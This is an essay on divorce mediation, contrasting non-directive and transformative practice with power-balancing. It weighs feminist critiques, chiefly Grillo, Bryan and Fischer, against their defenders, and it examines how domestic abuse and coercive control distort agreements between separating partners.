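# Power Imbalance, Domestic Abuse and Mediators Who Decline to Protect the Weaker Party

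## Mediation, non-directive practice and domestic abuse

In mediation, a third party with no power to decide a dispute helps the people in it talk and, if they wish, reach agreement. Separating couples use it to settle who keeps the house, what one will pay the other and where the children will live. Mediators disagree about how far they should shape the terms, especially when one partner dominates the other. Some practise non-directive mediation, which means they do not steer the parties towards any outcome or judge whether their choices are fair. Critics, many of them feminist lawyers and advocates for abused women, argue that this lets the stronger party win.

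### What a mediator does, and why courts use one

A mediator helps the parties reach their own decision, whereas a judge imposes one and a lawyer advises and argues for one side. Under AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), which the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts wrote with the American Bar Association, the mediator owes help to everyone taking part, not to any one person. A qualified mediator may explain how the court process works, but may not give legal advice or press anyone to settle. Either party may stop at any time. These rules rest on the principle of self-determination, which means that the parties decide freely whether and on what terms to agree. The standards have no legal force until a court or regulator adopts them, though several American mediation bodies have endorsed them.

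Bush and Pope (2002), in *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*, say people usually come to mediation to save money and time, stay out of the legal system, keep a working relationship, and put the dispute behind them. Courts send people to mediation because settlements save public money and shorten the wait for other cases. Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, point out that only public benefits can justify ordering people to mediate, since anyone who wants the private benefits can choose mediation voluntarily. In custody cases, AFCC also counts the chance to hear the child's own views as a benefit.

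An order to mediate compels the parties to attend but not to agree, though the distinction is not always clear. *Compromise, coercion, and delay*, a study of mediation between hospitals and families over children's medical treatment, notes that either side could leave without agreeing. It also reports concerns that an imbalance of power could push people into taking part or agreeing. Disputes between hospitals and parents are very different from those between husbands and wives, but the same difficulty arises in both.

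### Three styles on a scale of intervention

The mediation trainer Zena Zumeta describes three styles of mediation in *Styles of Mediation*. If a couple were arguing over the husband's pension, an evaluative mediator might tell him that a judge would probably split it, and that fighting on will cost more than he stands to save. This style grew out of judges' settlement conferences, and most of its practitioners are lawyers. A facilitative mediator would ask what each of them needs the money for, help them list options and keep the discussion in order, without predicting what a court would do. She runs the process but leaves the decision to them. A transformative mediator lets the couple control the process as well, including what they discuss and when they stop.

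Zumeta reports that the mediation writers Leonard Riskin and Samuel Imperati place the styles on one scale, from transformative practice, which is the least interventionist, to evaluative, which is the most. Many practitioners mix them. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger, who introduced the transformative model in a 1994 book, object to this because they think a mediator can practise only one approach coherently at a time.

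Bush and Folger also mention "activist" mediators, who guard the parties against domination and unfairness. These mediators have no obvious place on the scale, because steering a couple is different from protecting the weaker partner. For example, an evaluative mediator who tells a frightened wife that her claim is weak intervenes a good deal without protecting her.

The transformative model starts from Bush and Folger's claim that conflict harms people more by leaving them confused, unsure of themselves and closed off from the other person than by losing them money or denying them a right. These effects reinforce each other. People become more hostile as they feel weaker, and their hostility provokes hostility in the other party. The mediator's task is to support the parties in reversing this process through empowerment and recognition. Empowerment is a party's regained ability to think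 clearly, speak and decide for themselves, and recognition is their growing ability to consider the other's point of view.

Bush and Pope illustrate empowerment and recognition with Susan and Jim, a fictional sister and brother in dispute over the family firm. Susan is empowered when she hears the mediator repeat her words, works out what she has been trying to say, and says it more clearly. Jim shows recognition when he begins to see Susan again as a loving daughter to their dying father, though he still disagrees with her completely.

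The mediator may support these shifts but not produce them. Bush and Folger call this "supporting – but never supplanting" each party's decisions, and they apply it to every choice, about procedure as well as terms. They argue that a mediator who tries to make a party stronger breaks this rule, because people gain strength by deciding for themselves and at their own pace. In practice the mediator listens, reflects back what each person has said without softening it, summarises, and asks what they want to do next.

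In Bush and Folger's sense, "empowerment" addresses a person's weakness compared with how that same person felt before the conflict. They say that almost nobody escapes this weakness, whatever their initial "power position". A rich and confident husband can therefore need empowerment as much as his wife does, and one mediator can support it in both at once. Power-balancing, by contrast, means deliberately helping the weaker party or restraining the stronger one so that they bargain more equally. Much of the later argument depends on whether empowerment can serve the purpose of power-balancing. The example of Susan and Jim does not settle this question, because they share the firm's profits equally and neither is afraid of the other.

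### Where unequal power comes from

Narine's *Power Imbalances in Mediation* uses the mediation researcher Joan Kelly's definition of power as a person's ability, within a relationship, to influence or change an outcome. Between separating partners, power has several sources.

Money is the most obvious source of power. The richer partner can hire a lawyer and wait out a long delay, while the poorer one may need this month's rent and settle early for less than the law would give. Information also gives power, since whoever kept the family accounts knows what there is to divide, and the other partner may not know which documents to ask for. So does status, which can come from age, education or gender. Narine cites research on how readily listeners believe men over women. Fear gives power to anyone willing to use threats or force. Attachment to the children can weaken the more devoted parent,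 who may give up money to avoid a fight over custody.

Narine stresses that power shifts with the topic. In a traditional marriage, the husband may be strong on alimony but weak on visits, because he expects a court to favour the mother. This is a good reason not to decide too quickly who the weaker party is. These shifts in power are less reassuring where there has been abuse. *Post-separation abuse*, a review of how researchers use that concept, finds that abusive former partners seek sole custody more often than other parents, and often win it even with violence on the record. Fear, unlike money or information, also need not stay with one topic, so someone afraid of a former partner may be afraid whether they are discussing the pension or the school run.

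### Abuse, and why it can work without a threat

WHO's *Violence against women* defines intimate partner violence as behaviour by a partner or ex-partner, including controlling behaviour, that causes physical, sexual or psychological harm. The screening studies find such abuse in a large share of mediated family cases. Most of the research, like the examples here, concerns women whom men have abused, though men and people in same-sex couples suffer abuse as well.

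Coercive control is a pattern of threats, surveillance, isolation and punishment by which one partner dominates the other, with or without physical violence. The idea comes mainly from the American scholar Evan Stark. Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, explain that it replaces an older view of abuse as separate assaults between which the victim was free to act. On Stark's account, some tactics work indirectly. The abuser makes his victim dependent on him by cutting her off from friends, taking her money and regulating small details of her day. Violence and intimidation work directly, by making the consequences of refusal too severe. The abuser refines these tactics by trial and error on a person he knows intimately, and over time her "space for action" shrinks.

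One example is Terri Friesen, a Māori woman in New Zealand who agreed to let her story be told. Her partner did not let her go shopping or look at other people. She ran away ten times, and he came after her with armed associates.

Leaving an abusive partner does not reliably end the partner's control. In April 2023 the UK extended its offence of controlling or coercive behaviour to cover conduct after a relationship has ended. *Coercive Control and Mother–Child Relationships*, a study of how mothers talk to their children about abuse, describes the time just after separation as the period when the risk of homicide is highest. Divorce mediation often takes place during or close to this period.

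*The Culture of Battering and the Role of Mediation in Domestic Violence* (Fischer, Vidmar and Ellis, 1993) gives the fullest account of how abuse can affect a supervised conversation in which nobody raises their voice. Every couple builds up a private language of looks, gestures and half-phrases. In an abusive couple, that language carries threats, which are credible because the abuser has carried them out before. Fischer, Vidmar and Ellis retell a case that an advocate for battered women described to Congress. Before a court-ordered session, a husband threatened his wife with violence if she spoke against him, and told her that he would scratch his nose during the session to remind her. A mediator would have had no reason to see the gesture as a threat. In another session, which Ellis attended as a mediator, a man shoved a pen violently across the table, and his partner lost her composure.

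After enough years, the abuser no longer needs to give the signal. Fischer and colleagues describe women who had learned the rules so thoroughly that they enforced them on themselves. One mother kept her four boys out of the living room, and then out of the front garden, because she had learned to sense her husband's displeasure before he expressed it. In *Is It Safe Enough*, a study of therapists' decisions about whether to keep working with violent couples, a couple therapist described a single severe assault that still governed a couple's life 13 years later.

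Fear of retaliation can lead the weaker party to accept less than a court would award. Suppose a court would probably give a wife half of £40,000 in savings, and her husband offers £5,000. Most people would refuse. If she expects a beating for refusing, or years of litigation over the children, she may accept and be right to think it the safer choice. The mediator hears a clear and calm yes. StopVAW, a website run by advocates on violence against women, warns that a woman may show no fear while she weighs her legal interests against her safety. The wife has been told that she can leave at any time, but she has a real right of exit only if she can stop the mediation without being punished for it. A mediator can promise that the session will end, but has much less control over what happens afterwards.

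Much of Fischer and colleagues' material comes from interviews with 83 women who had gone to court for protection from their partners, so it describes more severe control and cannot show how common such control is among mediated couples. They heard of the nose-scratching case second-hand. They also distinguish a relationship with isolated assaults from a "culture of battering", which combines abuse with systematic domination and a habit of hiding or minimising both. They leave open which is more common among violent couples. The distinction matters for mediation because a woman whose husband once hit her in a quarrel may be quite able to bargain with him, while a woman whose husband dominates her may not be, even if he has never hit her.

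### Joint, shuttle and video sessions

In a joint session, both parties sit in the same room with the mediator. Facilitative mediators mostly work this way, with private meetings in between. Transformative mediators have a stronger reason to hold joint sessions because, as Zumeta explains, only the parties can give each other recognition, so they need to meet. In shuttle mediation, which evaluative mediators use routinely, the parties stay in separate rooms and the mediator carries proposals back and forth. A session can also take place by video or telephone, with each party at home or in a lawyer's office.

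AFCC lists shuttle and remote sessions among the changes that may make mediation safe where there has been abuse. Separate rooms stop one party from signalling to the other with gestures such as nose-scratching. They also give the mediator more influence, because each party hears the other only through her, and they remove the direct conversation that the transformative model depends on. On video, the parties can still see each other's faces and hands unless they turn their cameras off, and the mediator cannot tell who else is in the room. No format protects the weaker party after the session ends, when the parties may meet at the school gate under an agreement that requires them to keep talking.

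Whether couples with a history of domestic abuse should mediate at all remains a subject of "intense controversy", according to *Mediation*, a course unit for judges from the National Judicial Education Program (NJEP). A wife may give way on one point after another and then say that she is content. Under Bush and Folger's rule, a mediator who took up her case would be supplanting her decision, as her husband may have done for years. To critics such as the law professor Trina Grillo, who wrote about mediation's dangers for women, a mediator who stays out of it leaves the decision with the husband.

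## The feminist case against leaving the parties to bargain

In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo described many custody mediators in California who intervened in parents' decisions. Separating parents there who disagreed about custody or visits had to try mediation before a judge would hear them. Supporters promised that mediators would consider each family's circumstances instead of applying abstract rules, let parents express emotion and give them more control over their own lives. Grillo argued that mediators often took control away by discouraging parents from talking about principles or showing anger, and that this could particularly harm women.

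Critics of mediation charge that mediators steer women into bad agreements, and also that mediators who refuse to steer leave women to bargain alone against stronger partners. The two charges are easy to confuse, and the same mediator can do both, for example by cutting short a wife's complaints about her husband and then leaving the couple to settle the money by themselves. But the charges call for opposite remedies. Non-directive practice appears to answer the first because the mediator steers less, but it worsens the second problem by giving the stronger partner more freedom to impose his terms.

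### Being reasonable, staying calm and looking ahead

Grillo's colleague Joshua Rosenberg replied to her the same year with *In Defense of Mediation*. By his figures, parents spent about three hours with the mediator on average, over two or three sessions. They ordinarily came without lawyers. In that time, according to Grillo, they learned that the mediator thought a good parent was reasonable, kept her temper and talked about the future.

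Being reasonable meant looking for a compromise instead of establishing who had done wrong. Grillo thought this weakened some women's claims. A wife who believes her husband has wronged her can say that he owes her something. If the mediator rules out discussion of fault, she can only state a preference that differs from his, and it is then easy to split the difference. Grillo described an acquaintance who ended up blaming herself after spending time in a setting that ruled out fault-finding. The danger is greater after violence. Some mediators work from family systems theory, which explains each family member's behavior as a response to the others. Grillo feared that such a mediator would see a beaten wife's own habits as the reason for the beatings.

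A mother may also already half believe that an angry woman is a bad parent. When the mediator hushes her for the children's sake, she takes it as confirmation and may drop her demand along with her anger. Grillo also disliked the opposite technique, letting a woman vent so that everyone can move on. She thought a woman who only vents learns nothing from her anger about what she will not accept. In a lawsuit, a lawyer could at least express her anger for her.

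Mediation that focuses on the future leaves out much of the past. In a mediation manual that Grillo quoted, Jay Folberg and Alison Taylor wrote that the parties' past matters only as it bears on the present or helps to predict their future needs and behavior. Grillo answered that parents who may not discuss principles or history have no basis left for a decision. A mother's reason for distrusting a father nearly always lies in the past, and if she can't discuss it, her distrust looks like spite.

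Mediators apply all of this to husbands as well. Grillo thinks it weighs more on wives because women tend to be more "relational", meaning that they see themselves through their ties to other people and feel guilty about putting their own needs first. Rosenberg replied that nobody had shown that women as a group do worse in negotiation for this reason. That is a fair objection to the generalisation, but Grillo's case against compulsory mediation requires only that some women are like this, because California sent them to mediation along with everyone else.

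### Linda, Jerry and Kenny

One of Grillo's composite cases, which Rosenberg retells to dispute it, brings these rules together. Linda worked in a child care centre so that she could keep her small son, Kenny, with her. Her husband, Jerry, worked for a railway, and his unpredictable schedule took him away about three nights a week. After they divorced, Linda looked after Kenny and Jerry saw him now and then. This lasted a year and a half, until Jerry took a new home a thousand miles from theirs. Kenny was then three and a half. Jerry married again and wanted his son to spend a good deal of time with him.

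Kenny went to stay with his father, Jerry, for Thanksgiving. Jerry and his new wife were out during the day, so they left him at an unlicensed day care where the staff regularly used corporal punishment. The couple had planned to send him home after the holiday but kept him until Christmas.

Linda took these worries to mediation. The mediator would not listen to them, and blamed her for being angry with Jerry and anxious about Kenny. The mediator then decided that Kenny should spend every other month with his father. If Linda did not agree, the mediator would recommend that the court give Jerry sole custody.

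The mediator in this story proposes the terms and threatens Linda with a recommendation to the judge if she doesn't agree, so Jerry hardly has to bargain with her. Mediators in some Californian counties could carry out that threat, because local rules had them advise the judge when the parents failed to agree. A non-directive mediator would not have proposed terms or threatened her with a recommendation. The case is therefore strong evidence against steering, but no evidence against mediators who decline to steer.

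With a non-directive mediator, though, Linda would still have had to deal with Jerry. The mediator could have reflected her account of Thanksgiving back to her until she knew exactly what she wanted to say, and she might have said it well, but Jerry could then have said no. He had already kept Kenny a month longer than planned, and Linda had not been able to stop him.

### Prejudice in an informal room

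Richard Delgado and four co-authors (1985), in *Fairness and Formality*, raised a different worry about taking disputes out of court. They drew on psychological research suggesting that many people hold prejudices but act on them only where the setting allows it. In a courtroom, the robes, the rules of evidence, the public record and the chance of an appeal remind everyone that they owe each other equal treatment. A private office has few such reminders. Delgado and his co-authors concluded that informal processes suit people of similar standing, and that someone from a disfavoured group who faces a more powerful opponent is safer in court.

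Grillo relied on similar evidence when she argued that mediators may be more willing than judges to act on bias. Rosenberg answered that bias depends on what a group approves of, regardless of how formal its proceedings are, and gave the Ku Klux Klan as an example of a formal group. He added that the judge and local lawyers are insiders in a courtroom and can unite against the outsiders who appear there. In Alameda County, where he had worked as a mediator, 13 of the court's 21 mediators were women and six were people of colour, while all the family court judges were white men.

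The Klan is a poor counter-example to Delgado's claim, which concerns formal settings where people officially owe each other equal treatment, because Klansmen never thought they owed it. The staffing figures are better evidence, though they come from one county. Neither Delgado nor Rosenberg compared mediators with judges handling similar couples, so the argument about informality is still an inference from how people behave in other settings.

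Delgado's reasoning applies to husbands as well as mediators. A judge can order a man to stop talking over his wife, but a mediator who leaves the couple in charge of how they speak to each other can only point out that he keeps doing it and wait for one of them to act.

### How unequal resources become unequal terms

The charge against mediators who do not steer can be set out as a short argument:

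1. Separating partners usually differ in money, information, confidence and fear, and the husband usually has the advantage.
2. When two people settle terms by themselves, the one with the advantage tends to get the better terms.
3. A non-directive mediator leaves the terms to the two people.
4. So non-directive mediation tends to produce terms that favour the husband.

Non-directive mediators would accept that they leave the terms to the couple. Drawing on research in sociology and psychology, Penelope Bryan (1992) argued in *Killing Us Softly* that husbands on average bring more resources to divorce mediation than wives do. She divided these resources into tangible ones, such as income and education, and intangible ones, such as status, self-esteem and the expectation of doing well, and held that husbands on average have more of both.

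Divorce tends to widen the gap in income. Lenore Weitzman estimated, in widely quoted figures that Rosenberg repeats, that women's standard of living fell by 73 per cent in the first year after divorce and men's rose by 42 per cent. Richard Peterson later reanalysed her data and found a fall of 27 per cent for women and a rise of 10 per cent for men. Even on Peterson's figures, the wife has more reason to settle early.

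The effect of expectations is harder to see. Suppose a judge would probably order a husband to pay £900 a month in support. His wife has never earned much or seen the accounts, and she hopes for £500. He opens at £300 and they settle at £450. She gets most of what she hoped for, but only half of what a judge would probably have ordered. Nobody has made a threat, and if the mediator asks whether she is happy with the figure, she will sincerely say yes.

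Rosenberg cites Gerald Williams's study of lawyers' negotiations, in which cooperative negotiators did at least as well as competitive ones. The study does little to answer Bryan, because the lawyers were professionals bargaining for clients, not spouses bargaining for themselves, and the worst results went to a small group who were cooperative and ineffective. Rosenberg also cites surveys in which success in negotiation was linked more to being strong-willed than to being intelligent, which is close to Bryan's own view of intangible resources.

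Her claim about husbands is about averages, and it will be false of some couples. A wife who runs the family business may have the advantage over a husband who stayed at home with the children. The same argument then implies that he will get the worse settlement, and a mediator who leaves the terms to the couple will do as little for him as for a wife in the weaker position.

### Abuse as domination

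In Bryan's account, the husband wins because he has more to bargain with. Fischer and colleagues describe relationships in which the partners do not really bargain at all. They argue that mediators treat abuse as the product of conflict between two people and use methods for reducing conflict. In a "culture of battering", one partner makes the rules and the other obeys them or is punished. An argument may set off a beating, but the abuser is usually using it to enforce a rule, so resolving the argument leaves the rule in place.

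One man in a study by the psychologist Angela Browne offered in writing to stop his violence if his partner accepted a list of conditions. The children had to tidy their rooms without being told and never argue with each other. He could come and go as he liked, and have a girlfriend if he wanted one. She had to have sex with him in the ways he specified. She "agreed", and he went on sexually assaulting her until his death.

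Fischer and colleagues report that battered women commonly talk to their partners about the abuse, partly to find out exactly which rules they must follow to avoid it, and that many of the men promise to stop. These conversations superficially resemble a settlement, since two people discuss a problem and exchange promises. A mediator who helped such a couple reach another agreement would be helping them do what they already do at home.

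One of the 83 women Karla Fischer interviewed had a husband who marked up the television guide each week, in yellow for what the family would watch and in pink for what they would record. The family had to keep to this schedule even on evenings when he was out. When he wanted his wife to stop talking, he drew a line with his index finger. "I feel like I never had an opinion on politics or on life," she said. Self-determination requires a person to know what she wants, or to be able to find out with the help of a patient listener. This woman probably could not have found out in three hours with her husband beside her.

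The objection to explaining abuse as conflict applies particularly to Bush and Folger's transformative model, which starts from conflict and aims partly at recognition, where each party considers the other's point of view. A woman who can detect her husband's displeasure before he speaks may have little need to learn recognition, because her safety has depended for years on considering his point of view.

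Fischer and colleagues do not deny that these couples have real disputes over property and custody, but they apply their objection to those disputes as much as to the abuse itself. Money was among the means of control for 61 per cent of the women in Fischer's sample, and 36 per cent said that the man had threatened their family or friends. A dispute over maintenance or weekend visits gives such a man another chance to use the same methods.

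They would exclude from mediation only couples with a culture of battering, but a count of violent acts is not enough to identify those couples. The Conflict Tactics Scale, the questionnaire family violence researchers used most, covers acts ranging from discussing an issue calmly to using a knife or gun, but does not record whether one partner lives under the other's control. A mediator also cannot count on either partner to mention the abuse.

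Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, argues that compulsory mediation makes violence at home a private matter again, after the battered women's movement had worked to make it a public one. She says this leaves abusers less accountable and weakens victims' legal protection. Fairer bargaining would not meet this objection. If she is right, a wife could come away with half of everything and the state would still have failed her, because a non-directive mediator will not tell her husband that what he did was wrong, and nobody in authority has done so.

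### Rosenberg's defence of mediation

Rosenberg had come to mediation through Grillo and taught a course with her. He accepted that mediators as bad as the ones in her stories existed, but he objected to judging mediation by them. Some doctors have raped their patients, he wrote, yet nobody assesses medicine by those cases. Most of her stories also involved mediators who advised the judge, and he was defending only those who had no such power. A competent mediator would have asked Jerry how he thought Linda would take his next promise after what happened at Thanksgiving, and discussed with both of them what long separations from a parent might do to Kenny.

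Rosenberg is right that composite cases cannot show how often something happens, but they can show how it could happen, which is some reason to look for it. Grillo also thought frequency mattered less when the state compels people to take part: "That many reportedly find mediation helpful does not mean everyone does." Rosenberg compared mediation with compulsory schooling, which society keeps even though it makes a few children miserable. The comparison is weaker when the harm is a beating, and he accepted that abuse cases might need an exception.

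He answered the stories with surveys. Among parents who had to mediate, 75 to 80 per cent were satisfied and glad that the court had sent them, about twice the share who were satisfied with court hearings. Women reported even more strongly than men that mediation had made them more confident about standing up for themselves. Much of this evidence came from Mary Duryee, who directed the family court service in Alameda County, where Rosenberg had been a mediator.

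Satisfaction is a poor test of whether the weaker party lost out. A wife who hoped for £500 and got £450 would say she was satisfied. Another who gave up her share of the house might say the same because she was relieved to get home unhurt. Robert Emery and Melissa Wyer (1987) found higher depression scores among mothers about a month after voluntary mediation, and Rosenberg conceded that these mothers may have been troubled because they believed they had given up more than they had to. He added that no other study had repeated the result, and that both parents in this study thought mediated settlements were better for the children.

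He also argued that courts have the same faults in a worse form. A woman on the witness stand speaks only when someone questions her, and may never say what matters most to her. A judge can threaten her with contempt for an outburst that a mediator would try to understand. A judge who favours an undeserving father can also impose the outcome he wants, whereas a mediator can only encourage the mother to agree to it.

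This is a good answer to the complaint about steering. It is less convincing about domination, because a judge's power to impose terms can also help an abused wife. She does not have to agree to anything, so her husband gains less by frightening her into saying yes. Whether women in fact get better terms from judges is a separate question for outcome studies.

Rosenberg largely conceded that one party usually negotiates better than the other and that mediated terms will reflect this. But he argued that the same is true of terms couples work out on their own, and that unless there has been physical abuse, few courts look closely at whether those terms protect both parties. He also thought that parents in compulsory mediation are those who least need protection from their own tendency to give in, because they have already left the marriage and refused their partner's terms. Any agreement they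 reach is tentative, and they can show it to a lawyer or a friend before committing to it.

These points have some force against Bryan, since a wife who can afford a lawyer could learn that £450 is half of what a judge would order. They have much less force where there is fear. A woman may refuse her husband's terms by letter from her sister's house and still give way when he is sitting opposite her. If she agrees because he will hurt her for refusing, a week to think it over does not help, because he can hurt her just as easily for changing her mind. Rosenberg treats physical abuse as an exception in several places, and says that the public interest in stopping it takes precedence over parents' freedom to decide for themselves. That exception does not cover a husband who controls the money and the visitors but never hits or threatens anyone.

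Rosenberg defends a mediator who tries to prevent one party from accommodating the other too much, stops threats, and regards protecting the parties as part of her job. If a father drinks and forgets his visits, she takes a full history of the drinking, helps to arrange visits around it, and may explore whether he would go into treatment. Such a mediator might meet most of Grillo's and Bryan's objections. Rosenberg's defence does not extend to non-directive mediators who decline to do these things. Bush and Folger defend them on a different ground, that a party gains strength only by making her own decisions.

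Rosenberg complained that Grillo's article faults mediators both for correcting an imbalance of power and for leaving it alone, and puts them in the same bind over anger and fairness. Grillo contradicts herself less than he thought, because steering a woman badly and abandoning her are different wrongs, and a mediator who helped her well would commit neither. But his complaint exposes a difficulty for the critics, since a mediator who is free to protect the weaker party must first decide which party that is and what would help. Linda's mediator also relied on her own judgment of a family, and she was badly wrong.

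The two colleagues' final positions were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Grillo wanted to make mediation voluntary, not abolish it. Rosenberg objected that either spouse could then refuse it, so a husband could force his wife through a long and costly trial. He suggested keeping mediation compulsory by default but having a trained screener check custody filings for people it might harm. He also suggested an alternative in which parents could opt out after spending an hour or so with a mediator who explained what they were declining.

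California already had some protections. Mediators had to see the parents separately if one had a restraining order against the other, and several counties let a spouse who alleged abuse bring a supporter. These measures are worth having, but they all depend on somebody knowing about the abuse. A woman who had told no one and had no restraining order would go into the same room as her husband.

### The critique after thirty years

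Karen Tokarz (2021), in *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation*, says Grillo's article was influential during mediation's formative years in the United States, when state and federal courts were exploring and expanding its use. Kelly Browe Olson (2021), in *Post-Grillo*, credits the article with positive change, above all in how mediation programmes screen cases before accepting them, but finds that other concerns remain. According to Olson, Grillo's original complaints included mediators who were not neutral, compulsory sessions without lawyers, and a false sense of empowerment.

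Better screening, if it works, would have met part of Grillo's case and most of what Fischer and colleagues asked for. It does very little about the inequality that Bryan described. A frightened wife may answer the screener truthfully and so avoid a joint session. The wife who hopes for £500 a month is not afraid of her husband, and he has never hit her. She will pass the screening and then bargain with a man who knows that a judge would order £900.

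## Power-balancing and the transformative mediators' reply

Mediators were arguing about unfair agreements in disputes over dams and power stations ten years before Grillo's article. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, held that a mediator must answer for the fairness of an agreement even when all the parties are happy to sign it. Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that nobody could take on this duty and still be a mediator.

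### Who answers for the terms

Susskind, who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared environmental disputes with labour disputes. Labour mediators judged their work by whether both sides accepted the deal and kept to it. That standard might be good enough for a union and an employer, who speak for most of the people affected and will face each other again in a few years, but he thought it was not good enough for a dispute over a dam. In the Foothills dispute near Denver, the people who would drink and pay for the water had no chance to choose a representative, although the agreement might one day leave them without enough water.

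Susskind was also concerned about unequal power among the people who did take part. A strong party can hold out until the others sign for a small gain because the alternative is nothing. He wanted mediators to avoid such agreements because other people would learn from them that this kind of pressure is acceptable. In his view, a mediator might have to build up the weaker side's ability to negotiate. The mediator should probably turn down a dispute if power was so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement was unlikely, and withdraw if one party wanted terms that were unjust to another party or to somebody absent.

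In disputes between husband and wife, the test for turning down a case would miss some of the worst ones, because a frightened wife will accept almost anything, which makes a mutually acceptable agreement more likely. The test for withdrawing works better. It also covers children, who are affected by decisions about maintenance and visits but seldom attend the mediation.

Stulberg answered that people confide in a mediator only because he is neutral. For example, a negotiating team may be divided over one of its demands and want to hide this from the other side. It can tell the mediator, who then argues in front of everyone for dropping the demand, so that the team can give way without losing face. If the mediator had terms of his own in mind, the team would have to consider how he might use what it told him. The Foothills mediator was a congressman who had publicly backed one side's position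 beforehand, and Stulberg doubted that the parties could have spoken to him freely.

Stulberg also asked who had authorised mediators to decide what was right. If mediation could not protect the public, he thought people should use another procedure, because a mediator who tried to protect the public would be acting as one of the "philosopher-kings". A mediator who told the parties in advance could honestly offer such a service, but Stulberg thought it should have another name.

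Stulberg's neutral mediator can still challenge the parties, however. Stulberg imagined an employer and a union agreeing on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should press them on whether it is lawful, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, whether the authorities would overturn it, and whether it is really in their own interest. If they still want it, he can withdraw. Stulberg said that a mediator who does so acts as a moral agent and not as a mediator, like a soldier ordered to do something terrible. So even the leading defender of neutrality would let a mediator ask a wife whether her terms were against her own interest, and refuse to help if the answer troubled him.

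Stulberg assumed that people negotiate because they cannot get what they want without the other side's cooperation, and that either side may refuse to take part. An abusive husband needs his wife's signature, but he may be able to get it by frightening her at home. If he has, a neutral mediator protects a result the husband secured before the session began.

Bush and Folger, in *Mediation and Social Justice* (2012), report that most of the field has since moved towards Susskind's view. Stulberg (2012) still defended neutrality. He noted that Susskind avoids calling the mediator a "neutral intervener" and prefers "n+1", where n is the number of parties with a stake in the dispute.

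### Restraining one spouse and steadying the other

John Haynes, one of the founders of divorce mediation, believed that mediators had a responsibility to correct a power imbalance if it kept a couple from negotiating a fair agreement. He cited bargaining research suggesting that people with equal resources divide things about equally, while people with more resources demand a larger share.

Bush and Folger quote Haynes's account of one session. A husband ignored what his wife was saying and then called her story crazy, and she lost her temper. Haynes held out his hand to stop her and repeated her point "minus the unnecessary adjectives and decibels". Her husband now had to answer the point and could no longer provoke her into losing control. Haynes wrote that he had disempowered the husband and empowered the wife.

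Haynes cut off the wife's anger, and Grillo had objected to mediators who hush angry women. But Haynes kept her demand under discussion, whereas Grillo complained that the demand often disappeared along with the anger. A transformative mediator would have repeated the wife's words with the anger left in. Such a mediator would also deny that Haynes had empowered anyone in the transformative sense, because the wife's position improved only when somebody else spoke for her.

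Mediators can also balance power outside the argument. Christopher Moore, whose textbook many mediators use, suggests helping the weaker party to find and organise information, plan how to negotiate, and develop the resources to keep going. This could greatly help the wife who hopes for £500 a month, because once she knows that a judge would order £900, she can ask for it.

Fear is harder for a mediator to correct. Haynes could step in because he heard the insult, but he would have had no reason to if the husband had scratched his nose as a threat that only his wife understood. A frightened wife may also already know what a court would give her, so more information would not change her answer.

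### What Bush and Folger concede

Bush had rejected the idea of the mediator as protector by 1989. He disagreed with two popular views of the job, that mediators should settle as many cases as possible and that they should make sure nobody gives up their legal rights. Because mediators, unlike judges, cannot demand evidence or test it, he thought people who need protection should look for it in court. In his view, the mediator's proper task was to support the parties' own choices and their recognition of each other, which became the core of the transformative model.

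In 2012 Bush and Folger went further and accepted most of the critics' case, calling them "probably right" about the risks of mediation as people usually practise it. They found no substantial research showing that mediated terms are fair when the parties have unequal power. One well-known study of small claims found instead that members of racial minorities more often than not did worse in mediation than in court, while other people more often than not did better.

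Transformative mediators do not think power-balancing would protect the weaker party. Courts and other institutions that send people to mediation mostly want quick settlements, and a mediator who depends on them for work has a reason not to look too closely at the terms. She also cannot correct an advantage she does not know about. If a husband is hiding a savings account, she has no power to make him disclose it.

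Even a mediator who knows that the parties are unequal may help the wrong one. Most mediators come from majority groups, and Bush and Folger argue that mediators find it easier to follow people who talk and reason as they do. Common rules of mediation, such as taking turns and controlling strong emotion, favour the same people. The mediator may therefore see a calm husband as the reasonable one and his wife as the problem.

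In *Mediation Power Imbalances*, Nigel Dunlop, a New Zealand mediator, gives an example of how hard it can be to say who is weaker. The wife speaks the language better, is healthier and has the stronger legal case. Her husband has been violent to her, has a better lawyer and is in no hurry to settle. Dunlop thinks it is pointless to add these up. He would ask whether fear and domination leave the wife unable to negotiate freely, and he would not presume an answer, even if she says she is strong enough. This is a better question for cases of abuse because a mediator can answer it without working out who has more power overall. Dunlop treats eagerness to settle as ordinary bargaining weakness, which does not make mediation unfair. But a wife may be eager to settle because she is afraid, so a mediator would have to ask about that too.

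A mediator who helps one party can also lose the other's trust. Bush and Folger take this argument from Stulberg. Once a husband decides that the mediator is on his wife's side, he will stop listening when the mediator questions his demands or suggests alternatives. Too little help leaves the inequality in place, but too much may make him walk out. They also cite Stulberg's later warning that help can go to the wrong person, since a mediator who makes sure that both parties are fully informed may teach the husband that his position is stronger than he had thought.

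Their last objection is that a mediator who helps the weaker party will not be there to protect that party afterwards. They imagine a discrimination complaint by a minority employee against a white manager who is more articulate and knows the regulations. The mediator helps the employee win fair terms, but back at work the manager can ignore the agreement or punish the employee for asking. The employee had good reason to fear retaliation and might never have spoken up without the support of the mediator, who encouraged him to take a risk that she does not share.

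This is the most serious objection where there has been abuse, since a violent husband can do worse than a hostile manager. The point about trust matters less, because if a husband will take part only as long as nobody helps his wife, it may be better for the mediation to end. The point about hidden information also counts against Bush and Folger. A wife who does not know about a savings account cannot make a good decision about it, however well the mediator supports her. A power-balancing mediator can at least refuse to go on until both spouses produce their bank statements.

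### The lion and the lamb

Bush and Folger illustrate the danger with a saying of Howard Bellman, an experienced labour mediator who stayed strictly neutral between unequal parties. Bellman used to say that after mediation the lion is still a lion and the lamb is still a lamb. He said his job was to "make the lion-lamb relationship clear to the lamb", and he did not encourage weaker parties to act as if they were strong.

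Bellman apparently thought the weaker party might misjudge its position and need somebody to explain it. That may be true of a small union facing a large employer. It is less likely to be true of an abused wife, who has studied her husband for years and knows what he is like, even if the mediator does not.

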